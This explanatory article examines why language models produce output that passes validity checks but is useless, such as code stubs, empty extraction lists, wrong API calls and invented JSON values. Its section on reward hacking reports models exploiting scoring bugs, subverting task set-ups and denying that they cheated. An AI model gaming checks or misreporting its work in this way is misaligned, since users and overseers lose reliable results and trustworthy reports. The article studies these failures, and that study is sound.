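# Why language models give valid but useless output when the task is hard

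## What a valid but useless output is

Much of the text that large language models write now goes to other programs rather than to people. Those programs can only use text in a certain form, such as a data file with a fixed layout, code that compiles, or a proof in a formal language. Developers therefore check the form automatically and discard output that fails. The check can confirm that output has the right form, but it is a much weaker test of whether the output does the job. On hard tasks, a model sometimes produces valid but useless output, which passes the check but does little or none of what the task requires.

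Suppose a user asks for a function that plans delivery rounds. Given a list of orders and a list of vans, it should find each van a route, reach every customer within the promised hour and keep the total distance low. This is a hard problem, and the model returns two lines:

```python
def plan_routes(orders, vans):
    pass
```

The first line, the signature, is correct. The second is `pass`, a statement that does nothing, which programmers use as a placeholder until they write the real code. Both lines are valid Python, but the function plans no routes, whatever orders it is given.

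A *validity check* is a mechanical test of form that an output passes or fails, such as parsing, compiling, verification by a proof checker or running a given set of tests. The *intended task* is what the user wanted done, which the validity check captures only partly. The check is a *hard constraint* when no output that fails it gets through. Developers can enforce a hard constraint while the model is writing, by blocking text that would break the rule, or afterwards, by rejecting finished outputs that fail.

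The two lines above are a *placeholder*, an output that passes the check but contains little or nothing specific to the task. In code, the usual placeholder is a *stub*, a function with a valid signature whose body is empty, returns a fixed value or only marks work to be done. A *weak output* also passes and addresses the task, but it omits or loosens part of what the user asked for. A route planner that assigns every order to a van but ignores the promised delivery hours is one example. Weak outputs are probably more troublesome in practice, because a reader notices an empty body immediately but may need an afternoon to notice that the planner ignores the hours.

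One way to identify a placeholder is to check whether the same output would be valid for a different task. A function whose body is just `pass` parses whether the request was for delivery rounds or exam timetables. An empty list that fits the required format for "side effects named in this leaflet" fits it for every other leaflet too. The test gives evidence but is not conclusive, so somebody still has to look at the task. Some leaflets name no side effects, and an empty list is then the right answer.

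A stricter check can rule out one placeholder, but often another will pass. If a function must return a list, a type checker would reject `pass` but accept `return []`. A test with one real order would also reject the empty list, but might accept a delivery planner that sends every van to every customer. Each added condition brings the easiest passing output somewhat closer to the task, but the author of the check has to think of each one.

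### How a model picks its words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Aboulalaâ stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) that this whole set of probabilities is the model's output, and that choosing one token from it is a separate decision. The rule for making that choice is called the decoding method.

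*Sampling* draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one for each candidate token and each as long as that token's probability. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.45, the dart still misses it more than half the time. Developers usually adjust the pieces first. A low "temperature" lengthens the long pieces at the expense of the short ones, and truncation removes the shortest altogether. *Greedy choice* takes the longest piece at every step. *Beam search* tries to find the most probable text as a whole. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one token, keeps the best-scoring results and repeats.

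The most probable text as a whole can be very odd. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so nearly every further token makes it smaller. Suppose a model gives `pass` a 1% chance of opening the function body and is certain to stop after it. The most likely real route planner is 100 tokens long, each with a 95% chance, so its probability is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%. The stub, at 1%, is more probable. Sampling would produce the stub about once in a hundred attempts. Greedy decoding would never produce it, because it takes the 95% token every time. A beam search wide enough to keep the stub on its list would return it.

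Researchers saw this effect in translation and open-ended writing well before anyone asked models for verified code. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) surveys earlier findings that text generators often produce generic text and sometimes no text at all, and that results can get worse as the search gets better. Many of those studies attribute this to a bias toward short sentences. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), the average length of the output fell steadily as the beam widened.

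Yoshida and Goyal (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a model without any error could show this. If the training text contains even a tiny amount of low-entropy noise, meaning strings with so little variety that a few exact forms hold all the probability, one of those strings can become the most probable text of all. Good answers are far more common taken together, but their probability is split over an enormous number of wordings. The stub in the invented example becomes the most probable text in this way.

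A standard correction is length normalization, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as dividing the sum of the log token probabilities by the text's length raised to a power between 0.6 and 1. A power of 1 compares averages per token, and the real planner (0.95) then scores far higher than the stub (0.1, the geometric mean of 0.01 and 1). According to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems have also largely abandoned beam search and now use sampling with truncation by default. A stub that is only the most probable single text should therefore be rare in ordinary use, although other steps between the model and the user can make it common again.

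### Where the easy output can win

Generation, retries and training can each favor an easy valid output over a real solution. During generation, the model produces the easy output if its tokens are the probable ones, or if software that blocks rule-breaking tokens leaves few others. Retrying can favor the easy output without changing the model's probabilities. In training, developers reward the model for outputs that pass a check, and if the check scores a stub and a real solution alike, the real solution earns no more reward than the stub.

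The procedure is to prompt the model, check its output, and repeat until an output passes. It requires sampling because greedy decoding and beam search always return the same text for the same input, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. It is popular because the share of problems with at least one correct answer keeps growing as more samples are drawn, roughly as a power law, across mathematics, code and formal proofs.

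As a hypothetical example, a model writes a stub in 5% of its attempts, and the stub always passes. The other 95% are real attempts at the function, whether or not they work. On an easy task, 80% of the real attempts pass. Out of 100 attempts, 5 stubs and 76 real attempts pass, so stubs make up 6% of the accepted outputs. On a hard task, only 2% of the real attempts pass. Now 5 stubs and an average of 1.9 real attempts pass, so stubs make up about 72% of the accepted outputs. The model writes stubs just as often on both tasks, but their share of accepted outputs rises on the hard one because fewer real attempts pass.

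| Honest attempts that pass | Average attempts until something passes | Stubs among first accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2 | 6% |
| 20% | 4.2 | 21% |
| 5% | 10.3 | 51% |
| 2% | 14.5 | 72% |
| 0.5% | 18.3 | 91% |

In general, if a model writes stubs at rate *s* and its honest attempts pass at rate *h*, the share of stubs among first accepted outputs is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*h*). As *h* falls toward zero, this share rises toward one, however small *s* is. Limiting the number of retries does not reduce the share. With at most ten attempts on the 2% task, about half of the runs end with nothing accepted, and stubs still make up 72% of the outputs accepted in the other runs. Rejecting the stubs does help, but a genuine success on that task then takes about 53 attempts on average, compared with 14.5 for a success of any kind.

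The user seldom knows how hard a task is for the model, but the number of attempts is a clue, so a late success deserves more suspicion than an early one. Suppose half the tasks are of the 80% kind and half are of the 2% kind. Then 11% of the outputs that pass on the first attempt are stubs, compared with 71% of those that first pass on the fifth, because nearly all the easy tasks have already passed by then.

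This assumes that attempts are independent and that the rate of stubs is constant. Either assumption could be false. A retry loop that gives the model the error message changes the odds for the next attempt, for better or worse. A model may well write more stubs when the task is hard, which would make the results in the table's hard rows worse.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) derived the same relation from Bayes' theorem for wrong answers of any kind and tested it on mathematics problems. They sorted problems by how many attempts it took before an automatic verifier accepted one, then asked human experts to mark a sample of the accepted responses. When the second attempt was the first to pass, 28% of the accepted responses were wrong, compared with 35% at three or four attempts and 49% at five to eight. A language model that marked the same kind of sample found only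 about half as many errors, so an automatic audit would have understated the problem. The wrong responses were worked solutions containing mistakes rather than stubs, but they passed the check for the same reason.

For code, the best-known evidence comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each exercise in HumanEval and 50 to each in MBPP, both sets of short Python exercises. They then ran the solutions that passed the original tests against much larger hidden test suites. The weaker the model, the more of its passing solutions failed the hidden tests. Exercises with poor tests accounted for most of the effect. In many cases a weak model with unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a much stronger model. If a wrong solution does at least as much harm as a right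 one does good, the best number of attempts is often below ten, and for some weak models it is zero.

The models in that study are old, but the pattern seems to hold for newer ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between a model's accuracy and its rate of false passes on extended versions of both collections and on CodeContests, a set of competition problems.

How far the argument applies depends on the check. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) warns that unit tests, which only compare a program's results with expected ones, are less comprehensive than proof checkers and can pass wrong code or fail right code. Stroebl and colleagues go further and class proof checkers as oracles, meaning checks that never accept a wrong answer. That holds when someone else states the theorem, but a model that also writes the statement can write a trivial one and prove it correctly.

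### Hallucination, refusal and reward hacking

Several better-known failures overlap with this one, and hallucination is the closest in everyday talk. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods, and gives the example of a model that supplied three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday after being told to answer only if it knew. A hallucination is specific and false, whereas a placeholder is barely specific and may contain no claim that could be false, as with `pass`. But if a data format requires a date of birth, an invented date is both a valid output and a hallucination.

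The incentives are also similar. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. A hard constraint can penalize admitting uncertainty even more. If the output must be valid Python, the software rejects a plain English "I don't know" and asks again until the model writes something else. Kalai and colleagues also mention a degenerate model that never errs because it answers "I don't know" to every question. A test that counted only errors would give this model a perfect score.

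A refusal makes it clear that the work wasn't done, but a placeholder passes the check, so the next program carries on as if it had a route planner. The two can overlap. A stub that raises the error "delivery hours not supported" will parse, and it also shows the caller what is missing. Developers can make an admission of failure valid output by adding an error field to the data format or agreeing on an exception in the code.

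Reward hacking and specification gaming are harder to separate from valid but useless output, because some such output is a case of them. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In their example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over, which was easier than lifting it. They blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm. A correct specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Such conditions are easy to forget.

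Reward hacking is the usual term when training or scoring is involved. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, from the proxy used in its place, such as a human rating, another model's score or a test result. Reward hacking occurs when optimization systematically makes a model more likely to produce outputs that maximize the proxy but degrade the true objective. They argue that the proxy fails because it gives many different behaviours the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may earn equal marks. A parser is an extreme case because it gives the same mark to every program that parses, from `pass` to a finished route planner.

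A stub that a retry loop accepts fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition but need not fit Wang and colleagues', because the loop doesn't change the model. Plenty of reward hacking also involves no placeholder. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had exploited bugs in its scoring code or subverted the task set-up to get impossibly high scores. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how one of OpenAI's automatic scorers gave higher marks to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models in training learned to mention them. Such outputs can be long, elaborate and specific. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several distinct mechanisms of reward hacking, including exploiting the visible tests, tampering with the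 environment in which the code runs and neglecting qualities that nobody measures, and warns against pooling them into a single rate. Of these, neglecting unmeasured qualities is the closest to weak output.

METR also raises the question of intent. The models it tested showed awareness that their behaviour went against what users wanted, and disavowed cheating when METR asked them about it. A model can produce a placeholder without any such awareness or intent. People describe these outputs as the "path of least resistance", which is harmless as long as the phrase describes the outputs and doesn't imply that the model feels effort or wants to avoid it. In the retry example, the easy path is the kind of output with the larger product of two rates, how often the model writes it and how often the check accepts it. That product is 5% for stubs (5% times 100%) and 1.9% for honest attempts (95%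 times 2%).

The literature has no single name for the pattern. Logicians and verification researchers say *trivial* or *vacuous*, and programmers say *stub* or *placeholder*. Krakovna and colleagues call the flipped block a *degenerate* solution, but *degenerate* can also mean the repetitive and empty text that researchers found under beam search. *Lazy* also has more than one meaning. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for models that leave out parts of a request with several instructions, which is weak output. It suggests that most of the misses come from simple omission rather than missing knowledge. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) uses it for models that rely on accidental cues in the examples in their prompts, and found that larger models did this more.

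## Empty answers and unintended code when decoding is constrained

*Constrained decoding* blocks rule-breaking tokens while the model writes, instead of rejecting finished outputs. Any output the model finishes will therefore pass the check. But blocking a bad token doesn't ensure that the model picks a good one, and what it writes instead depends on which tokens the rule still allows. In experiments, the results have included empty lists, calls to the wrong function, and code that ran on until the software cut it off.

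### How token masking works

The usual technique is *token masking*. The developer writes the rule as a grammar (a set of patterns that defines every acceptable text), and the software repeats four steps.

1. The model assigns its probabilities for the next token, as usual.
2. An incremental parser, a program that can read unfinished text, works out which tokens may come next. A token qualifies if at least one valid text begins with everything written so far plus that token.
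3. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and scales up the rest until they add up to one.
4. The decoding method picks one of the remaining tokens. The token that ends the text qualifies only when the text is already complete, and picking it stops the process.

Suppose the grammar accepts lists of numbers in square brackets, and the model has written `[3, 5`. It gives a probability of 50% to the word "and", 30% to a comma and 20% to the closing bracket. The mask removes "and", so the comma rises to 60% and the bracket to 40%.

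An ordinary compiler can't do the second step because it expects a complete program and would report `[3, 5` as an error. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built a checker that enforces both syntax and typing rules on unfinished programs in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare what type of value each variable holds. Running it on the whole vocabulary at every step was so slow that every task hit a five-minute limit. Their software therefore draws a token first, checks only that one, and draws again if it fails. With Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. Even so, if each token had an independent 0.6% chance of rejection, about 45% of 100-token programs would have at least one rejection.

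### The empty list

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (Geng, Josifoski and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest case of a placeholder answer under constrained decoding. The task was closed information extraction, in which a program reads a passage and lists its facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. For a passage about a film, one fact might connect the film to an actor through the relation "cast member". Every name had to come from a fixed list of 2.7 million entities and 888 relations in Wikidata, a public database. The grammar allowed any number of facts, including zero.

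They ran LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, gave each a few worked examples in the prompt, and used a beam search that kept two partial texts. At every model size, the top-ranked output was consistently the empty string, and the second-ranked output was a real list.

The models could produce better answers than the empty string. When Geng and colleagues skipped the empty string and scored the most probable non-empty output, masking raised the largest model's F1 score from 17.5 to 36.0. (F1 combines the share of the correct facts that the model found with the share of its stated facts that were correct.) Because they scored outputs this way, the empty answers don't appear in their main results.

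They hypothesize that the search returns an empty answer because that answer is complete after one step, while a list loses probability with each further token. Only two tokens are allowed at the first step, the one that opens a fact and the one that ends the text, and a beam of two keeps both. Suppose ending at once has a probability of 0.2 and opening a list 0.8, and the list needs 20 more tokens at 0.7 each. The full list then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0006. The empty answer is more than 300 times as probable, so a search for the most probable text returns it, although sampling would open a list four times out of five.

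The less sure the model is of each token, the sooner the empty answer scores higher than the list. At a probability of 0.7 per token, this happens after four more tokens, and at 0.95 only after 28. Being unsure of the facts can therefore lead a model to give the empty answer, which is one way for difficulty alone to produce a placeholder. The mask makes this more likely, because without it the end token would have to compete with the whole vocabulary at the first step and would often drop out of such a narrow beam.

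A length-normalization power of 1 is enough to fix the invented example, but in the experiment LLaMA-13B still returned the empty string at powers of 1, 1.5 and 2, and produced a real list only at 2.5. This suggests length was not the whole problem. For the empty string to score higher at a power of 1, the list's tokens must have been less probable on average than the end token. Geng and colleagues point to the notation. The marked-up format that the grammar imposed may have been unnatural for models trained on human language, especially without training on the task.

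Training models to follow instructions helped a little. Vicuna-13B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-13B, ranked a non-empty output first 46% of the time, but the smaller Vicuna-7B never did.

Geng and colleagues compare the effect to a finding by Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), who reported that the most likely output of neural translation systems is usually an empty string. It is unclear whether current models still do this under a mask. The mechanism requires a search for the most probable text and a rule that permits stopping immediately. Most systems now sample instead. Most of the later experiments on code described below also sample, so they don't test this mechanism.

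A developer could ban the empty list by requiring at least one fact, but the model would then have to invent one when a passage contains none. The same arithmetic would also favor the shortest list allowed. If a fact takes ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, adding a second fact multiplies the probability of the list by about 0.03. A search would then return one fact instead of two even if the model gave only a 3% chance to stopping after the first. An incomplete list like this is harder to spot than an empty one.

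### Masking against conditioning

Sampling mostly avoids the empty list, but masking also distorts what a model samples. Suppose a text can open with A or B. The model opens with A 90% of the time, but if it then wrote freely, only 1% of those texts would be valid. It opens with B 10% of the time, and 90% of those texts would be valid. Out of 1,000 free attempts, 9 valid texts would open with A and 90 with B. A developer who lets the model write freely and keeps only the valid texts will therefore see A in about 9% of them. Statisticians call this kind of filtering conditioning on validity.

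Masking gives a very different mix. Both openings can lead to valid text, so the mask blocks neither, and the model still starts with A in 90% of runs. The mask then forces those runs onto a path that the model would have taken 1% of the time.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) put this formally in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. If *P* is the probability the model gives to the next token, and *c* is the probability that an unconstrained continuation after that token would end up valid, then conditioning on validity chooses each token with probability proportional to *P* × *c*. This product is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B. Masking replaces *c* with 1 if any valid continuation exists, however unlikely, and with 0 if none does. The true *c* is intractable to compute because it depends on every text the model might go on to write.

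In their demonstration, they asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts any five-digit string starting with 1 but only one string starting with 0, namely 00000. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and once it had started with 0, the grammar allowed only more zeros, so the output was valid but did not end in 1 as requested.

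*AdapTrack* (Li et al., 2025) shows that the same thing can happen in everyday programming. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, has begun a function that should return the rank of a matrix. The model's most probable completion is `torch.matrix_rank` (57%), which newer versions no longer include, followed by its replacement, `torch.linalg.matrix_rank` (19%). When a mask allows only functions that exist, the most probable result becomes `torch.matrix_power` (58%) instead of the replacement, although the model originally gave `torch.matrix_power` a probability of only 0.2%.

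The mask allows the token `matrix` because several existing functions begin with it. After the underscore, the model gives `rank` a probability of 99.6%, but the mask blocks it, and the most likely remaining token is `power`. The finished call is valid code, but it does a different job from the one intended. It is too specific to count as a placeholder, and a reader skimming the program could easily miss the mistake.

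### Correcting the mask

Park and colleagues' correction, called ASAp, estimates *c* from previous runs. The first run is plain masking, so a user who wants a single output gains nothing. At each step the software records how much probability the mask removed, and after the run it works backwards through the text, lowering its estimate for each earlier token. After one run that produced 00000, the estimated total probability of valid strings starting with 0 is less than one in a billion, so the next run will almost certainly start with 1. With enough runs the estimates converge on the exact values.

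ASAp can need many runs. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp must encounter each error before it can discount it, so where many errors are possible it is about as slow as generating whole texts and discarding the invalid ones. Princis and colleagues (2025), in *TreeCoder*, compare ASAp with two other methods that also converge on the right distribution. One keeps a population of partial texts and periodically resamples them, which suits graphics processors but takes more memory. The other, used in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), repeatedly revises a complete text.

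Li and colleagues' method backtracks to correct the text during a single run. When the mask blocks `rank`, the method recalculates the probability of the earlier token `matrix`, which drops from 60% to 0.55%. It keeps `matrix` about 1% of the time and otherwise goes back and picks another token. They tested this on 419 functions from TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, whose names are longer in version 2 than in version 1. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave the right version 2 name for 6% of them without a mask, 11% with a mask, and 51% with backtracking. The gains were smaller but still large on 1,000 real files from GitHub. StarCoder2 7B, for example, went from 16% to 30% with a mask and to 41% with backtracking.

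In *The Parser Already Knows*, a more recent paper from the University of California, Los Angeles, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that the parser behind a mask already tracks the text's position in the grammar. They had a model write 1,000 texts for each grammar, recorded the parser's position and the next token at every step, and noted whether the finished text was valid. They used these records to train a very small predictor of *c* before generation. During generation, their software multiplies each allowed token's probability by the predictor's estimate and rescales the results.

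In their version of the binary example, the model is equally likely to write any five-digit string, so each of the 17 valid strings should appear one time in 17. But masking produces 00000 half the time. An ideal correction would cut the probability of starting with 0 from 1/2 to 1/17, and the rest of the string would then need no adjustment.

They tested the method with Mistral-7B, an open model, on logic formulas and database queries. Their best predictor came up to 113 times closer to the target than masking did, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and it added negligible delay. It came up to 235 times closer than ASAp did, but they stopped ASAp at 100 samples per grammar, before it had finished learning, because running it to convergence would have taken too much computation.

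The target in these comparisons is the model's own distribution over valid texts, which need not favor the intended task. On the earlier hypothetical model's hard task, stubs were 5% of attempts but 72% of accepted outputs, because the retry loop conditioned on validity by discarding failures. If a mask could enforce the same check, and both kinds of attempt began with allowed tokens, stubs would stay at 5%. The mask would force the other 95% into some valid form, whether or not they still worked. A perfect correction to the mask would bring stubs back to 72%. Correcting the mask helps most when the model's second choice is a good valid answer, as with `linalg.matrix_rank`, and could do harm when its most likely valid answer is a placeholder.

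### Type constraints and runaway code

Mündler and colleagues found that type constraints help models write working programs. They tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. When the models wrote solutions from scratch, the constraints removed 75% of the compiler errors on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. On average, the models solved 3.5% more exercises than they did without the constraints.

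Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied Mündler and colleagues' approach to the same six models and got the opposite result. They generated more than 100,000 programs, with ten runs at each of three temperatures and a limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds per program. The models solved significantly more exercises without the constraints in 22 of 24 combinations of model, collection and temperature, and the difference was not significant in the other two.

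The table gives the share of HumanEval exercises solved. The first pair of columns is from Mündler and colleagues, and the second is from Biagiola and colleagues at their lowest temperature. The unconstrained scores differ between the two experiments, so scores are best compared within each pair.

| Model | Unconstrained | Constraints on failures only | Unconstrained | Constraints on every program |
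|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% | 30.2% | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6% | 58.3% | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5% | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9% | 71.1% | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0% | 43.4% | 50.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 72.3% |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from which programs each group generated with the checker. Mündler and colleagues' checker covers only part of TypeScript. To approximate a checker that covers the whole language, they kept every program that compiled without constraints and regenerated only the rest. A program that doesn't compile can't pass any tests, so regenerating it could raise the score but never lower it. Biagiola and colleagues used the checker on every program, including those the model would have written correctly without it.

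The checker rejects a lot of valid code because it doesn't support imports, programmer-defined types, or forward references (calls to functions defined later in the program). Biagiola and colleagues took 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints and that the real TypeScript compiler accepted. The checker rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

In one exercise, the program must count even and odd palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. Without constraints, Gemma 2 2B called a function named `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript allows. The constraints forbade this call because the function did not exist yet. The model had already written `is`, so the checker steered it to `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The model then wrote a helper named `isN` that the program never called, and the code compiled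 but gave wrong answers.

In other runs, the same detour through `isNaN` led the model to repeat a token or phrase until it hit the limit. At the lowest temperature, constrained generation ran out of tokens in 2.4% to 6.7% of runs and out of time in 1.0% to 3.8%. Without constraints, neither figure exceeded 0.1%. For Qwen2.5 32B, most of the ten-point loss in the table came from code that didn't compile. The share of its programs that compiled fell from 98.1% to 90.9%, while the share that compiled but failed the tests rose only from 15.8% to 18.6%.

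Mündler and colleagues had also seen such loops and blamed them for the remaining compiler errors. In their example, CodeLlama 34B started to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such function. The checker blocked the call, so the model wrote `.toString` instead and kept chaining conversions, slices and joins without ever finishing the line.

These failures look very different from the empty list, probably because the grammars allow the text to end at different points. The extraction grammar accepted the end token at the first step. A TypeScript function that must return a value can't end in the middle of an expression or before its return statement, so a model that has gone wrong has to keep writing. This failure is easier to catch than a placeholder, because a program that hits the limit is usually incomplete and the compiler rejects it.

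One of the two remedies that Biagiola and colleagues tried was to train the model with a reward of 1 for each program that the checker accepted and 0 for any other. Qwen2.5 32B's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82% that it reached without constraints. For Gemma 2 2B the gap nearly closed, but only because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8% while the constrained score stayed at 32%. They attribute the fall to the reward, which is the same for well-typed programs whether or not they work. They also took the training exercises from the collections they tested on, so the gains on new exercises may be smaller.

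The other remedy was a checker that accepts the whole language. The test of this remedy switched to TOML, a simple configuration file format whose grammar is small enough to cover completely, and used 100 tasks with known answers. The complete grammar raised Gemma 2 2B's share of exact matches from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen2.5 32B, which already made few syntax errors, gained one percentage point, and Qwen3-Coder-Next, a newer model with 80 billion parameters, stayed at 62.5%.

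They then removed features from the grammar one at a time. Banning comments or dotted keys, a shorthand for nested settings, made no difference. Banning the optional space before the equals sign, which doesn't change what a file can express, cut Gemma 2 2B to 28.6% and left Qwen2.5 32B almost unchanged. Qwen3-Coder-Next, the best of the three until then, fell to 1.9%, and 97% of its runs hit the time or token limit.

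## JSON that fits the schema and gets the answer wrong

Most programs that take answers from a language model expect them in JSON. A JSON object is a set of named fields, each holding a value such as text, a number, a list or another object. The developer writes a *schema* that specifies the field names, the type of each value and which fields are required. It can also limit a field to certain values (an *enumeration*) or set a minimum length for a list. Software can enforce the schema by masking tokens or checking the finished object, but neither method compares the values with the source document.

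Suppose a pharmacy wants four facts from every medicine leaflet. The schema requires a name (text), a list of side effects, their severity ("mild", "moderate" or "severe") and the maximum daily dose in milligrams (a number). This record is valid:

```json
{
  "medicine": "N/A",
  "side_effects": [],
  "severity": "mild",
  "max_daily_dose_mg": 0
}
```

The whole record is a placeholder. Readers will recognize "N/A" as filler, but "mild" and 0 look like facts. A program that compares prescriptions with the maximum dose of 0 would report every one as an overdose.

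### Required fields with nothing to put in them

If a leaflet gives no maximum dose but the schema requires that field, the model still has to fill it in. It can write `null`, the JSON value for "nothing here", only if the schema allows it. Otherwise it has to write a number. A text field can hold "not stated", but an enumeration with no "unknown" option forces the model to choose a value that makes a claim about the medicine.

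Some developers tell models what filler to use when they can't fill a field. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests extraction from images, instructs models to put "#" in a required text field and the first permitted value in an enumeration without a default. A program can later search for "#", but it can't tell whether the first permitted value is a filler or the real answer.

The scoring rules in *ExtractBench* (2026) distinguish omissions, which leave out a value that the source contains, from hallucinations, which supply a value where the correct entry is null. If a schema requires a field and forbids null, an omission becomes an invented value, because a model that misses, for example, the dose in a leaflet still has to write one.

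In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen models social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked how people had reacted. The input did not contain the answer. The models answered in prose, in JSON with an "insufficient evidence" or null option for every field, or in JSON with required fields and no such option. The table gives the share of answers containing an invented reaction. Most of the figures come from 40 trials each.

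| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Nine open models (0.8 to 26 billion parameters) | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Only GPT-5.5 went from almost never inventing reactions in prose to always inventing them when the fields were required. Most of the open models were already inventing reactions in prose, so the required fields made little difference. Haiku's zero and Opus's low figure come largely from refusals. Haiku wrote an explanation instead of the JSON in all 40 trials, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. The models could refuse because Usman requested the schema only in the prompt.

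Usman then enforced the schema by masking for five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they couldn't refuse in prose. They invented reactions in 98% to 100% of trials, even when "insufficient evidence" was a permitted value. In about 200 trials, they never used that value in the three fields that described the reaction. The mask wasn't blocking it, because they used it twelve times in a fourth field, for how controversial the post was. Allowing null takes little effort and worked for GPT-5.5, but a developer using a small model would have to test whether the model ever outputs it.

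A second set of inputs, support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed, shows which fields models tend to fill with invented values. GPT-5.5 filled the required sentiment field with a concrete value in 20 of 20 trials, typically calling the customer "frustrated" based on a high priority and three earlier contacts. That may be a reasonable guess, but nothing in the record marks it as a guess. In the text field for a customer quote, the model always wrote that no quote was available. Opus returned a different JSON object, with a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. This breaks the schema, but a program can still read it.

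The inputs are synthetic and come from a single author, and a language model judged the prose answers. When a transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals did not come from general caution.

### Valid records with wrong values

Models also write wrong values even when the prompt contains everything they need. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured how much accuracy small models lose when software enforces a schema, compared with when the prompt only asks for it. The main test used three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and 1,000 generated problems of five kinds, including two-step arithmetic, true-or-false logic and tracking who holds a key. The enforced schema left no room for the model to work through the problem before answering.

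Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share with the right answer fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, mostly because outputs that would otherwise have been invalid now fit the schema. Many of the right answers in the prompt-only condition were in malformed objects that a program couldn't use. Excluding those, accuracy hardly changed (12.0% against 11.0%). However, more than a third of the prompt-only outputs visibly failed the validity check and could have been replaced by a retry, whereas almost every failure under enforcement passed it.

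Ray's second test is harder to explain away. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, and all its entries were valid whether or not the schema was enforced. With a prompt alone, 91.5% were correct, but with the schema enforced, only 48.0% were. In 102 of the 104 failures under enforcement, the only error was the length of the meeting. One request for 30 minutes became 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept. The requested length was in the prompt, so the model had nothing to work out.

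The loss persisted in a somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, which fell from 39.0% to 23.7% on the generated problems. SmolLM2-1.7B, however, improved under enforcement because it was bad at writing JSON without it.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) scored form and content separately for five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The 14 tasks included reading a receipt and writing function calls, which are JSON instructions for other software. The models' outputs fit the schema on 79% to 100% of the tasks without a grammar, and on all of them with one. Content scores also rose, from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.87 to 0.94 for Qwen3-0.6B.

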